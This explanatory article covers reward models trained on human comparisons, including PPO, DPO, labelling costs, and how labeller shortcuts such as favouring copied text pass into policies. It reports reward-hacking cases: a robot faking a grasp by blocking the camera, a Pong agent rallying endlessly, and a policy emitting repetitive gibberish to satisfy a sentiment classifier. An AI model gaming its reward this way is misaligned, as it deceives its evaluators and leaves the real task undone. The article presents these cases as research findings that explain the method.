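# Learning reward models from human comparisons, and how labellers' shortcuts such as favouring copied text get into them

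## Why train on human comparisons, and what can go wrong

Learning from human comparisons can train a computer program towards a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. People look at two or more of the program's outputs and pick the best one. A second program learns from these picks to predict what people would choose. The first program is then trained to produce outputs that the second predicts people would choose, much as a game-playing program is trained to raise its score. Researchers at two AI companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the method to modern neural networks in 2017, using simulated robots and video games, and OpenAI applied it to written text in 2019. The method's weak point is the human choices, because people paid to judge text sometimes rely on an easy sign of quality, and the program can learn to produce that sign instead of good text.

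### Goals that resist a formula

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error: the program acts, receives a number as its reward, and changes so that later actions earn more. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives examples of harder tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where anybody can recognize success but it is unclear how to compute it from a robot's sensors. An engineer can write an approximate formula, but the robot will then do whatever scores well on the approximation. Even in a simple case, making a simulated robot do a backflip, OpenAI researchers spent two hours on the formula, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). They found the result much less elegant than a backflip learned from about 900 human judgments,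 which took less than an hour to give.

Good writing is even harder to define with a formula. A formula for vividness might count words for colours and sounds, but a list of colours would then get a top score. A formula for summary quality would have to identify the important points in the article and balance coverage of them against length.

One way around the problem is to imitate people. A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, and a developer can train one further on human-written summaries until its output resembles them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes several weaknesses of this method. The training raises the probability of the exact words a person wrote, so it doesn't distinguish a harmless synonym from an invented fact. It also makes the model imitate every summary in the collection, including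 the careless ones. And during training the model always continues text written by a person, but in use it continues its own text, including any errors, which it was never trained to do. Still, imitation is cheap when the human texts already exist, and the case against it is incomplete. Stiennon and colleagues found that training on comparisons worked better, but they could not afford to commission an equivalent amount of high-quality human-written summaries to test imitation on.

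Another way round is to accept an approximate formula. For summaries the usual one is ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, which Chin-Yew Lin presented at a workshop in 2004. *ROUGE* (2004) describes a family of measures that count the words, or short runs of words, which a machine's summary shares with a reference summary, meaning one that a person wrote for the same text. In the simplest version:

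ROUGE-N = (runs of N words in the reference that also occur in the machine's summary) ÷ (all runs of N words in the reference)

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. Workshop slides by Lin (2004) contain a small example of what this misses. Take "police killed the gunman" as the reference. The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each contain three of its four words and one of its three word pairs, so they get the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores, although one of them has the wrong person dead. (ROUGE-L, a variant that looks for the longest sequence of words appearing in the same order in both texts, does separate them.)

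Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.26 and 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Raters disagreed with about 60 per cent of ROUGE's selections of good summaries. ROUGE ranks whole summarization systems fairly reliably when its scores are averaged over many articles, but training uses the scores of single summaries, which are less reliable.

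Training directly on ROUGE has this problem. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) got a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 out of 100 on news articles by rewarding ROUGE alone. They warned that a program can raise such a score without writing more readable text. A mixture of ROUGE and imitation scored lower, at 39.87, but they reported that its summaries were more readable. ROUGE also becomes less useful as models improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with their human judges about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but about 50 per cent, no better than chance, on summaries from their best models.

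### The parts and the loop

Suppose a housing association wants a short summary of the minutes of each of its meetings. It has a *base model*, a language model trained on a lot of text from the web, which can write something that looks like a summary but often gets the facts wrong. The association pays a person, the *labeller*, to read the minutes and four summaries from the model and pick the best. Each pick is one *comparison*. After thousands of comparisons, an engineer trains a second network, the *reward model*, which takes the minutes and a summary and outputs a number that is higher for the kind of summary labellers picked. The engineer then trains a copy of the base model to write summaries that get high numbers. This copy is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next word.

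Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set this up with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by present standards. The work goes in three steps:

1. *Collect comparisons.* The base model writes four outputs for each input and a labeller picks the best. Showing four spreads the cost of reading the input over more outputs than showing two would.
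2. *Fit the reward model.* Training adjusts the network until the outputs that labellers picked tend to score above the ones they passed over.
3. *Train the policy.* The policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely, with a penalty for straying far from the base model.

The engineers can then show labellers some outputs from the new policy and repeat the process. They use a reward model mostly because having people judge every output would be too expensive. A full training run in the 2019 work involved two million outputs, and labellers supplied at most 60,000 comparisons for it.

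Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10, but abandoned this approach. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and scores drifted as the policy's writing changed. When most scores were sevens and eights, a labeller following a simple strategy could pass the quality checks. Christiano and colleagues had also found that people were more consistent when comparing two things than when scoring one.

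### Two tasks and three collections of text

The first of OpenAI's two tasks was *stylistic continuation*. The model received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from BookCorpus, a collection of text from books, and continued it for 24 tokens in a certain style. Labellers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one version of the task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other, where they were instructed to count only physical details, such as how a scene looks or smells. A labeller can do this by reading a sentence or so and reacting to it, with no source to check it against.

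*Summarization* asks more of the labeller. The input was an article or post of up to 500 tokens and the summary could run to 75. According to the instructions, a good summary states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and a bad one includes information that is not in the text. The inputs came from two datasets:

- CNN/Daily Mail holds about 312,000 news articles with summaries. In the version that Paulus and colleagues used, which cuts off long texts, the average article has 632 tokens and the average summary 53.
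- Reddit TL;DR (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") holds about three million posts from the discussion site Reddit, each with a summary by the person who posted it.

In both, the human-written summary serves as the reference summary for ROUGE and as the model for imitation.

An *extractive* summary consists of pieces copied from the source, while an *abstractive* one puts the content into new words. A crude extractive method, *lead-3*, copies the first three sentences. It works fairly well for news because reporters tend to put the main facts at the top. In tests by Paulus and colleagues, lead-3 had a ROUGE-1 score of 39.2, compared with 38.3 for their own network trained by imitation alone. Stiennon and colleagues later found that their labellers preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail, and when the researchers checked by hand, they generally agreed. The same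 labellers rated simple extractive summaries of Reddit posts poorly. A labeller who likes copied text is therefore not necessarily making a mistake, since the quality of an extractive summary depends on the source and on what the copied sentences leave out.

### Where the method came from

Researchers had been trying to train programs from human ratings and rankings for years, mostly on small problems. Christiano and colleagues scaled this up to deep neural networks. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the clip in which better things happened. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots learned eight movement tasks nearly as well as robots that trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level. Each comparison took three to five seconds,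 so an experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

The same project produced an early case of a program that satisfied its judges without doing the task. OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators saw a flat picture and could not judge depth. They approved positions that looked like a grasp, and training made those positions more frequent, which explains the behaviour without any intent to deceive. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which let the evaluators estimate depth.

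In Pong, when the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly without trying to score. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* attributes this to the reward model sometimes overestimating rewards in situations where it had no human feedback. Collecting more comparisons later in training helps with this problem, but it would have done little for the grasping robot as long as the evaluators kept looking at the same flat picture.

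Two groups applied the idea to summaries in 2019. Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on 2,500 summaries rated on a three-point scale. They also turned the ratings into pairs and found that training on pairs worked slightly better. They then took an existing summarizer trained on ROUGE and replaced ROUGE with their reward model. On 20 news articles, three readers gave the higher rating to the new version 75 per cent of the time and to the ROUGE version 15 per cent of the time. Twenty articles is a small test, though the gap is wide. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers for comparisons directly and used them to train a whole language model. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for stylistic continuation. For summarization they used 60,000, and the language model mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

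### Choosing and judging

The reward model learns only from the labeller's choices, which may reflect the instructions or some quicker rule that the labeller follows instead. Suppose the housing association's labeller is tired and comparing four summaries of long minutes. One summary repeats sentences that the labeller remembers having just read, so the labeller assumes it is accurate and picks it. This is a *labeller shortcut*, the use of an easy cue (here, copied text) in place of the judgment that the association asked for. The shortcut often gives the right answer, which makes it hard to notice. But from enough picks like this one, the reward model learns to give copied text a high score, whether or not the sentences were worth copying, and the policy learns to copy. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that its summarization models matched the labellers'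 preferences, "though those preferences did not always match our own". Hiring more labellers averages out accidental slips, but a habit that the labellers share stays in the data. Grading the finished policy may not reveal the habit if the same people do the grading, because they are likely to grade by the same habit.

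## From comparisons to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

The housing association's engineer now has to turn the labeller's picks into scores. A pick doesn't show how much better the labeller thought the chosen text was, and people comparing similar texts often disagree, so the engineer first has to assume how scores relate to picks.

### A formula for choices

The usual assumption comes from a 1952 paper by two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the *Bradley-Terry model*, every item has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability

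P(i beats j) = p(i) ÷ (p(i) + p(j))

An item with twice its rival's strength wins two times in three. A neural network can also output negative numbers, so Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training with human feedback, writes each strength as exp(r), where r is the network's score. The formula then becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))) = σ(r(i) − r(j))

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 0.5 gives 0.62, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993.

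The labellers in the 2019 OpenAI work chose among four outputs, for which the formula extends to the *softmax*:

P(pick b) = exp(r(b)) ÷ (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + exp(r(3)) + exp(r(4)))

Suppose the four summaries have scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65, 1.00 and 0.61, which add up to 5.97. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102.

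Lambert calls Bradley-Terry a useful approximation, and cases that don't fit it are easy to find. In the softmax, the odds between two summaries don't depend on what else is on the list. Suppose a labeller likes all four summaries equally, and three of them are almost identical. Equal scores would give each summary a probability of 0.25. But the labeller might first choose between the two kinds of summary, and so pick the odd one out half the time. Training on those picks would give the odd one out a score about 1.1 higher than the others, although the labeller didn't like it any better.

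### The loss, and what training does with it

Training needs a number to reduce, called the *loss*. Here it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual pick:

loss = −log P(pick b)

If the labeller picks the first summary in the example, the loss is −log 0.455, or 0.79. A model that was only guessing would give each summary 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. If the labeller picks the fourth summary, the loss is 2.29. The engineer averages this over all the comparisons. For pairs, the same rule gives

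loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and guessing costs 0.69. Stiennon and colleagues used this pairwise version. The four-option loss in the paper by Ziegler and colleagues lacks its minus sign in print. Anybody who minimized the printed formula would make the labellers' picks less probable and end up with a network that prefers the rejected outputs.

The *gradient* gives the direction in which to change the scores to reduce the loss fastest. The chosen summary's score goes up in proportion to one minus its probability, and each of the others goes down in proportion to its own probability. In the example, one full step would change the first summary's score by +0.545 and the others by −0.276, −0.167 and −0.102, which would raise the first summary's probability from 0.455 to 0.64. Picks that the model gave a low probability change it the most, so if the labeller had picked the fourth summary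 instead, its score would have gone up by 0.898.

Training a real network can't change four scores in isolation, because all scores depend on the same weights. Raising the score of the chosen summary also raises the scores of other summaries that resemble it. The comparison data doesn't include the reason for the labeller's choice, so if the labeller chose a summary for its accuracy and it happened to consist of copied sentences, the update may raise the score of copied sentences too.

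### Only differences count

Adding 10 to all four scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every exponential grows by the same factor. This holds even if the added amount differs between inputs. Comparisons can therefore show that one summary of the March minutes beats another, but not whether it beats a summary of the April minutes. The network will score summaries for both months, but no labeller has compared a March summary with an April one.

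*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook that accompanies Lambert's course, points out that an answer is often chosen only because it is better than the alternatives shown. If all four summaries get the treasurer's name wrong, the labeller still has to pick one, and training raises its score.

Comparisons don't fix the reward's zero point, so the engineer has to choose one. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and scaled the reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the base model's outputs, which kept the scale steady as they retrained the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the reference summaries to 0. These choices matter when training also uses fixed rewards. For example, Ziegler and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any continuation that had no full stop in the required stretch of text, which works as a penalty only if ordinary continuations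 score around 0.

### Why comparisons, and why four options

Before combining the 1-to-10 ratings that OpenAI gave up, an engineer also had to *normalize* them, meaning convert one labeller's 7 and 8 and another's 4 and 9 to a common scale. Because the scores drifted, a conversion that worked in the first week could be wrong by the third. Comparisons don't need this conversion because they depend only on which output the labeller ranked higher.

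The price is that a comparison discards how much better the winner was. Ziegler and colleagues accepted that a rating can hold more information in the best case, but in their tests on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful. Some later projects tried to recover the lost information. Labellers for early versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, marked their preference on an eight-point scale running from one answer being much better to the other being much better. Meta's Llama 2 used such grades in the loss, by subtracting a margin m:

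loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

A strong preference then requires a wider gap between the scores. Meta dropped this margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone now reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" for training and keeps any ratings separately.

Offering four options also changes how much the engineer learns from one reading of the minutes. Picking the best summary shows only that it beats the other three, while ranking all four settles all six pairs. OpenAI used pairs from such rankings to train its 2022 model InstructGPT to follow instructions. Another method applies the softmax to all four summaries, then to the remaining three, then to the last two. In the example, this gives the ranking from first to fourth a probability of 0.455 × 0.51 × 0.62, or about 0.14, compared with 1 in 24 (0.04) for a random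 guess.

### Building the reward model

A reward model's score has to depend on what the text means, so engineers start with a copy of a language model. In their 2019 work, Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 that represents the text at each position as 1,280 numbers. Its last layer turns these into a score for each of 50,257 possible next tokens. They replaced that layer with a *linear head*, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a single score. The language model has no weights for this job, so the head starts with random ones.

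Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt Stiennon and colleagues' summarization system with openly available models and documented many such choices. Their reward is the score at the token that marks the end of the summary, where the network has read the whole text. They don't use the same head's outputs at earlier positions, which are nearly all negative.

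Ziegler and colleagues trained for one *epoch*, meaning one pass through the comparisons. On a second pass, the network can reduce its loss by memorizing which texts won, including where labellers made mistakes, and this doesn't help it score new texts. Huang and colleagues also made a single pass, through 92,858 comparisons, and Lambert describes one epoch as typical.

A single network could in principle serve as both reward model and policy, with one head for scores and another for words. This would reduce computation, and training it to write might improve its scoring. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to train such a network, without success. They had far fewer comparisons for the reward model than outputs for the policy. To keep a shared network good at scoring throughout policy training, they would have had to repeat the comparisons many times, and the network would have overfitted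 to them. They therefore trained two separate networks, both starting from the base model.

### Training the policy

The engineer trains the policy with *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. The policy generates a batch of outputs (1,024 at a time for the style tasks, 512 for summaries), and the reward model scores each one. Another network, the *value function*, predicts the reward. PPO makes an output's words more probable if its reward is higher than predicted, and less probable if it is lower. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. Once a word's probability has changed by a set proportion, changing it further in the same direction brings no extra gain. This limit is the "proximal" part, and it stops a few outputs that score well by chance from distorting the policy.

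The reward model scores only complete outputs, so the value function has to estimate what score a half-written summary will eventually get. Stiennon and colleagues initialized the value function with the reward model's weights and kept it separate from the policy, because if the two shared weights, early updates to the value function could damage what the policy had learned from ordinary text.

PPO does not maximize the reward model's score alone. Ziegler and colleagues used

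R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(policy(y given x) ÷ base(y given x))

where x is the input, y is the output, and the second term is the *KL penalty*. Suppose the policy is 20 times as likely as the base model to write a certain summary. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so with β at 0.1, the value for news articles in the 2019 work, the policy loses 0.30 from its reward. With β at 0.03, the value for Reddit posts, it loses 0.09. For an output that the policy writes less often than the base model does, the logarithm is negative and the term adds to the reward. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, though, the logarithm is never below zero. This average is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

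The penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single output, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks it also helped define the task, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vivid, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy with no penalty for moving away from the base model. As an artificial reward, they used a network trained to recognize positive Amazon reviews. When they gave the policy passages from different novels to continue, it produced nearly the same string each time, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The review network rated such text as 99.97 per cent likely to be positive. Rewarding the policy for variety instead of closeness to the base model also produced gibberish.

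A coding error at OpenAI showed that the penalty can keep a policy's text fluent even when the reward is wrong. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would usually have given incoherent text, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the policy still had an incentive to write natural language. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the policy soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, even after innocent openings. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished.

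A KL penalty therefore protects against text that the base model would almost never write. It protects much less against copied sentences, because the base model already copies sometimes and a policy can copy more often without moving very far from it.

Choosing β is awkward. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random starting conditions could end at quite different distances from the base model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they set a target distance and let a controller adjust β:

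error = (current KL − target KL) ÷ target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

With a target of 10 and a current KL of 15, the error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent. This is the most β can change in one step, so doubling it takes about 35 steps. The targets were 10 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms) for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. Ten nats means that a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the base model, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token over 24 tokens.

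### The best possible policy

For a given reward model and a given β, a formula gives the policy that earns the highest average R:

best(y given x) = base(y given x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for input x add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for r and put the result into the definition of R. The average of R then becomes

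average R = β log Z(x) − β × KL(policy, best)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals the best one.

Take the four summaries from before, and suppose that the base model writes only these, each a quarter of the time. The best policy would write them with these probabilities:

| β | Score 1.0 | Score 0.5 | Score 0 | Score −0.5 |
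|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

At β = 1, the policy produces each summary with the probability that the choice model gives for labellers picking it. At β = 0.1, it almost always produces the first summary, which labellers would pick less than half the time. A mild preference in the labels, including one for copied text, can thus become a near-certainty in the policy.

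Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point for each input, but the formula also shows why this does no harm. Adding a constant to every score for one input multiplies all its exponentials by the same factor, and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor.

Real training runs don't reach this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated it for the artificial review task by sampling many continuations from the base model and weighting each by exp(r ÷ β). After two million outputs, the length of their main runs, the policy trained with PPO got clearly less reward than the optimal one. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only for policies fairly close to the base model, because further from it the high-scoring texts were too rare to find by sampling.

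### Training without a separate reward model

PPO is expensive. Huang and colleagues note that it typically needs three or four models in memory at once, and that the policy has to keep writing new outputs for the reward model to score. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids both costs by using the formula for the best policy in reverse. Solved for the reward, it reads

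r(x, y) = β log(best(y given x) ÷ base(y given x)) + β log Z(x)

The Z(x) term would be very hard to compute, since it sums over every possible output. But it is the same for both outputs in a comparison, and the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference. So it drops out, leaving a loss that contains just the policy and the base model:

loss = −log σ(β log(policy(chosen) ÷ base(chosen)) − β log(policy(rejected) ÷ base(rejected)))

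The engineer can minimize this loss on the recorded comparisons with ordinary training. Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy has become twice as likely as the base model to write the chosen summary and half as likely to write the rejected one. The two logarithmic terms are then 0.069 and −0.069, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. For the model to assign a probability of 62 per cent to the labeller's choice, the ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's has to be about 150 times as large for the chosen summary as for the rejected one.

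DPO has no separate reward model, but it still contains a reward, since β log(policy ÷ base) gives a score for any text. It also uses the same choice formula and the same picks as reward-model training. If tired labellers chose summaries because they were copied, PPO teaches the policy to copy through the reward model, while DPO directly raises the probability of the copied summaries.

### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

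For some tasks, developers no longer need human preferences. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which mostly covers mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. This keeps labellers' shortcuts out of the judgment of correctness, but developers still have to decide how much correctness should count and whether to reward style or length as well. Code can also produce comparisons. In an example from Lambert's course, the model describes the ocean twice, once with an instruction to use only lower-case letters and once without it. A few lines of code check which description obeys the rule, and that one becomes the chosen answer.

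No program can check whether a summary of the minutes covers the right points, so developers still use human preferences for questions like this, or for which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. They also still use separate reward models here, and not only for PPO. In *rejection sampling*, which Meta used for Llama 2's chat model, the model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each request, the reward model picks the best one, and the developer trains the model to imitate the chosen answers.

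Language models, rather than people, increasingly make the comparisons. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that this became workable only with models about as capable as GPT-4. He acknowledges in his textbook that nobody outside the companies that train the latest models knows how much of the preference data behind them is human.

Some newer reward models are language models trained to reason about two answers before naming the better one. *C2* (2026) reports that they generalize better than reward models that output a single score, which it describes as sensitive to superficial features and weak on unfamiliar kinds of text. The training seems to matter, because Lambert finds that models merely prompted to judge tend to do worse than trained reward models on standard tests, although they are cheaper to set up and widely used.

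Many recent systems also give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the request at hand. A rubric makes it easier to see why a response was rewarded, but the reward can still reflect the labellers' habits. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge by them, and rewards both when the verdict matches a recorded preference. If the people who gave those preferences favoured copied text, a criterion that favours copied text will earn more reward.

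Other systems don't fit the judge to recorded preferences. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a judge reason from written principles, so its rewards depend on those principles and on how well the judge applies them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading language models score each answer against the rubric, then trains a smaller judge to reproduce the median score for each criterion. Using the median removes an occasional mistake by one model, but if most of the models make the same mistake, the smaller judge learns it.

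## What comparisons cost, and when to collect them

Before training anything, the housing association has to decide how many comparisons to buy, who should make them, and whether to buy them all at the start.

### Where the hours go

Labellers spend most of their time on a summary reading the source. Suppose the minutes of a meeting take 80 seconds to read and each summary takes 10. Choosing between two summaries then takes 100 seconds and gives one comparison. Choosing the best of four takes 120 seconds and gives three, since the winner beats each of the others, so the time per comparison falls to 40 seconds. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four outputs for this reason. The three comparisons share a winner, however, so they are less informative than three from separate meetings. The long reading time also makes shortcuts tempting, because a labeller who spends only 20 seconds skimming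 the minutes for sentences that match a summary can choose the best of four in 60 seconds instead of 120.

At two minutes each, 60,000 judgments take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $15 an hour, they cost $30,000. These numbers are illustrative, but they are the right order of magnitude for the 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues, who published 64,832 comparisons and report that their training data took thousands of labeller hours. A total of 2,000 hours would be just under two minutes per comparison, and 5,000 hours would be more than four and a half. The labellers chose between only two summaries, but they also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post.

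A project also pays for labels that are never used to train the reward model. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers in 2019, first had a few trusted people answer a large number of questions. It mixed the ones on which several of them agreed into the freelancers' work as tests, then dropped freelancers who did badly and threw away their data. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this overhead can easily exceed the cost of the useful labels in a short project. It was modest in their longer runs, and a team can spread it over several tasks by keeping the good workers.

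Their label counts exclude this discarded work but include repeats. To measure agreement, 5 per cent of the questions went to five labellers each, and the rest went to one. Every 100 questions therefore took 120 labels, so 60,000 labels covered roughly 50,000 different questions.

Researchers' time is harder to price. Ziegler and colleagues labelled about 100 example comparisons themselves to explain the task to Scale. Stiennon and colleagues labelled many more, and name their own time as a significant cost, along with labeller hours and computing. The computing for their larger policy came to about 320 days on a single graphics processor.

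### Prices in 2025 and 2026

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of reward models, reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per human comparison. Fewer than 20 trained people made 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months, spending 10 seconds to five minutes on each.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, use a higher figure of $1.30 per example, which they got by dividing a 2022 project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by the number of examples it produced. That project paid people to try to provoke harmful answers from language models, which is a different job from comparing summaries, so the figure is only a rough guide.

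Other recent prices are for simpler labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives prices for labelling opinions in a text, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives them for labelling hate speech in TikTok comments. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) gives general estimates per training example, and its estimate for human labelling dates from 2021.

| Source | What the price buys | From people | From an AI model |
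|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | One comparison | About $1.30 | $0.01 to $0.02 |
| *Balancing the Budget* | One training example | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.001 to $0.01 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | One example (three labels, if from people) | £0.41 | At most $0.0025 (self-hosted model), about $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | One hate-speech label | $0.083 | About $0.001 (GPT-5.2) |

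AI labels usually cost a small fraction of what people charge, but labels from GPT-5.2 Pro cost close to what crdworkers charge. That estimate allows 10,000 tokens per example, so using a strong model that reads and reasons at length can eliminate most of the saving.

Published prices for comparisons by experts are hard to find. If a specialist charges $90 an hour and takes two minutes per comparison, each comparison costs $3, and 60,000 of them cost $180,000.

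Labels can cost far more than the training that uses them. In *Balancing the Budget*, training a model with eight billion parameters on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a processor that rents for $1.75 an hour, while 10,000 human labels at 50 cents each would cost $5,000. Reinforcement learning needs much more computing than this kind of training. The 2020 project used 320 processor-days, which would cost about $13,000 at the same rental price.

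### What more comparisons buy

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, then measured how often each model predicted the labeller's choice on comparisons it had not been trained on. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the size of the model added about 1.8.

Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000, which is three doublings, raises accuracy by about 3.3 points. If the trend continued, the next 1.1 points would require another 64,000 comparisons, or more than 2,000 hours of labelling at two minutes each. A model twice the size needs no new labels, but it uses more compute every time it scores an output, and the policy produced a million outputs in training. At 64,000 comparisons, a larger model was probably a better choice than more labels. The trend comes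 from one task and may not hold elsewhere, and accuracy here measures only how well the model predicts labellers' choices, including those that came from shortcuts.

The 2019 results on summaries are less consistent. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with 60,000 labels to the one trained with 15,000 in 79 per cent of cases, but preferred the one trained with 30,000 to the one trained with 60,000 in 60 per cent. On news articles, the 60,000-label policy beat the 30,000-label one and narrowly lost to the 15,000-label one. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this to noise. Separate training runs varied considerably, so a run with few labels could by chance beat one with many, and repeating runs with fresh human labels was expensive.

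A project with too few comparisons can fail to improve the model. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes how its author used OpenAI's published code to train a model to write tunes, supplying about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds between November 2019 and January 2020. In a blind test, he preferred the trained model's tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons, slightly worse than chance. He suspects that he had too few ratings, but he doesn't rule out badly chosen settings.

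Training on too few comparisons can make a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, to imitate the summaries that people had chosen, then applied direct preference optimization to the same comparisons. An AI judge preferred the original model's summaries to the reference ones 41 per cent of the time. After training on 230 human comparisons, the figure fell to 20 per cent, and it took about 6,000 comparisons to recover. They explain that a little training damages a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it.

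### One label or three

With money for 60,000 labels, the association can have one person judge each of 60,000 comparisons, or three people judge each of 20,000 and take the majority. In the 2020 project, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72 per cent of the time, and the majority of three 77 per cent. The team still usually bought one label per comparison, to get as many comparisons as possible.

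Suppose each labeller independently matches the researchers with probability p. The majority of three then matches them with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which for p = 0.72 is 0.81. The measured 77 per cent is lower. Labellers may have made some of the same mistakes, but the researchers' own choices were noisy too, since on one set of comparisons they agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time.

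The argument for single labels is that fitting a reward model already averages over mistakes. If one labeller wrongly picks a summary with an invented fact, other labellers will reject invented facts in other comparisons, and the network learns from all of them. On the 2020 trend, cutting the number of comparisons to a third would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points, which the cleaner labels would have to make up for. Stiennon and colleagues did not report this exact test, but they tried other ways to get cleaner data. Leaving out labels given with less confidence made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help.

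This argument works for random mistakes, but when labellers share a shortcut, a majority vote can strengthen its effect. Suppose each labeller has a 60 per cent chance of picking the copied summary in a close contest. By the formula above, a majority of three picks it 65 per cent of the time, so the reward model learns a stronger preference for copying than any of the labellers has.

Several labels per comparison are more useful for evaluation than for training. Ziegler and colleagues used three labellers for each article when they tested finished policies. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 comparisons, each with two labels from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. It trained on one of the four labels, drawn at random to imitate usual practice, and evaluated against the majority label.

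### Offline, online and batched collection

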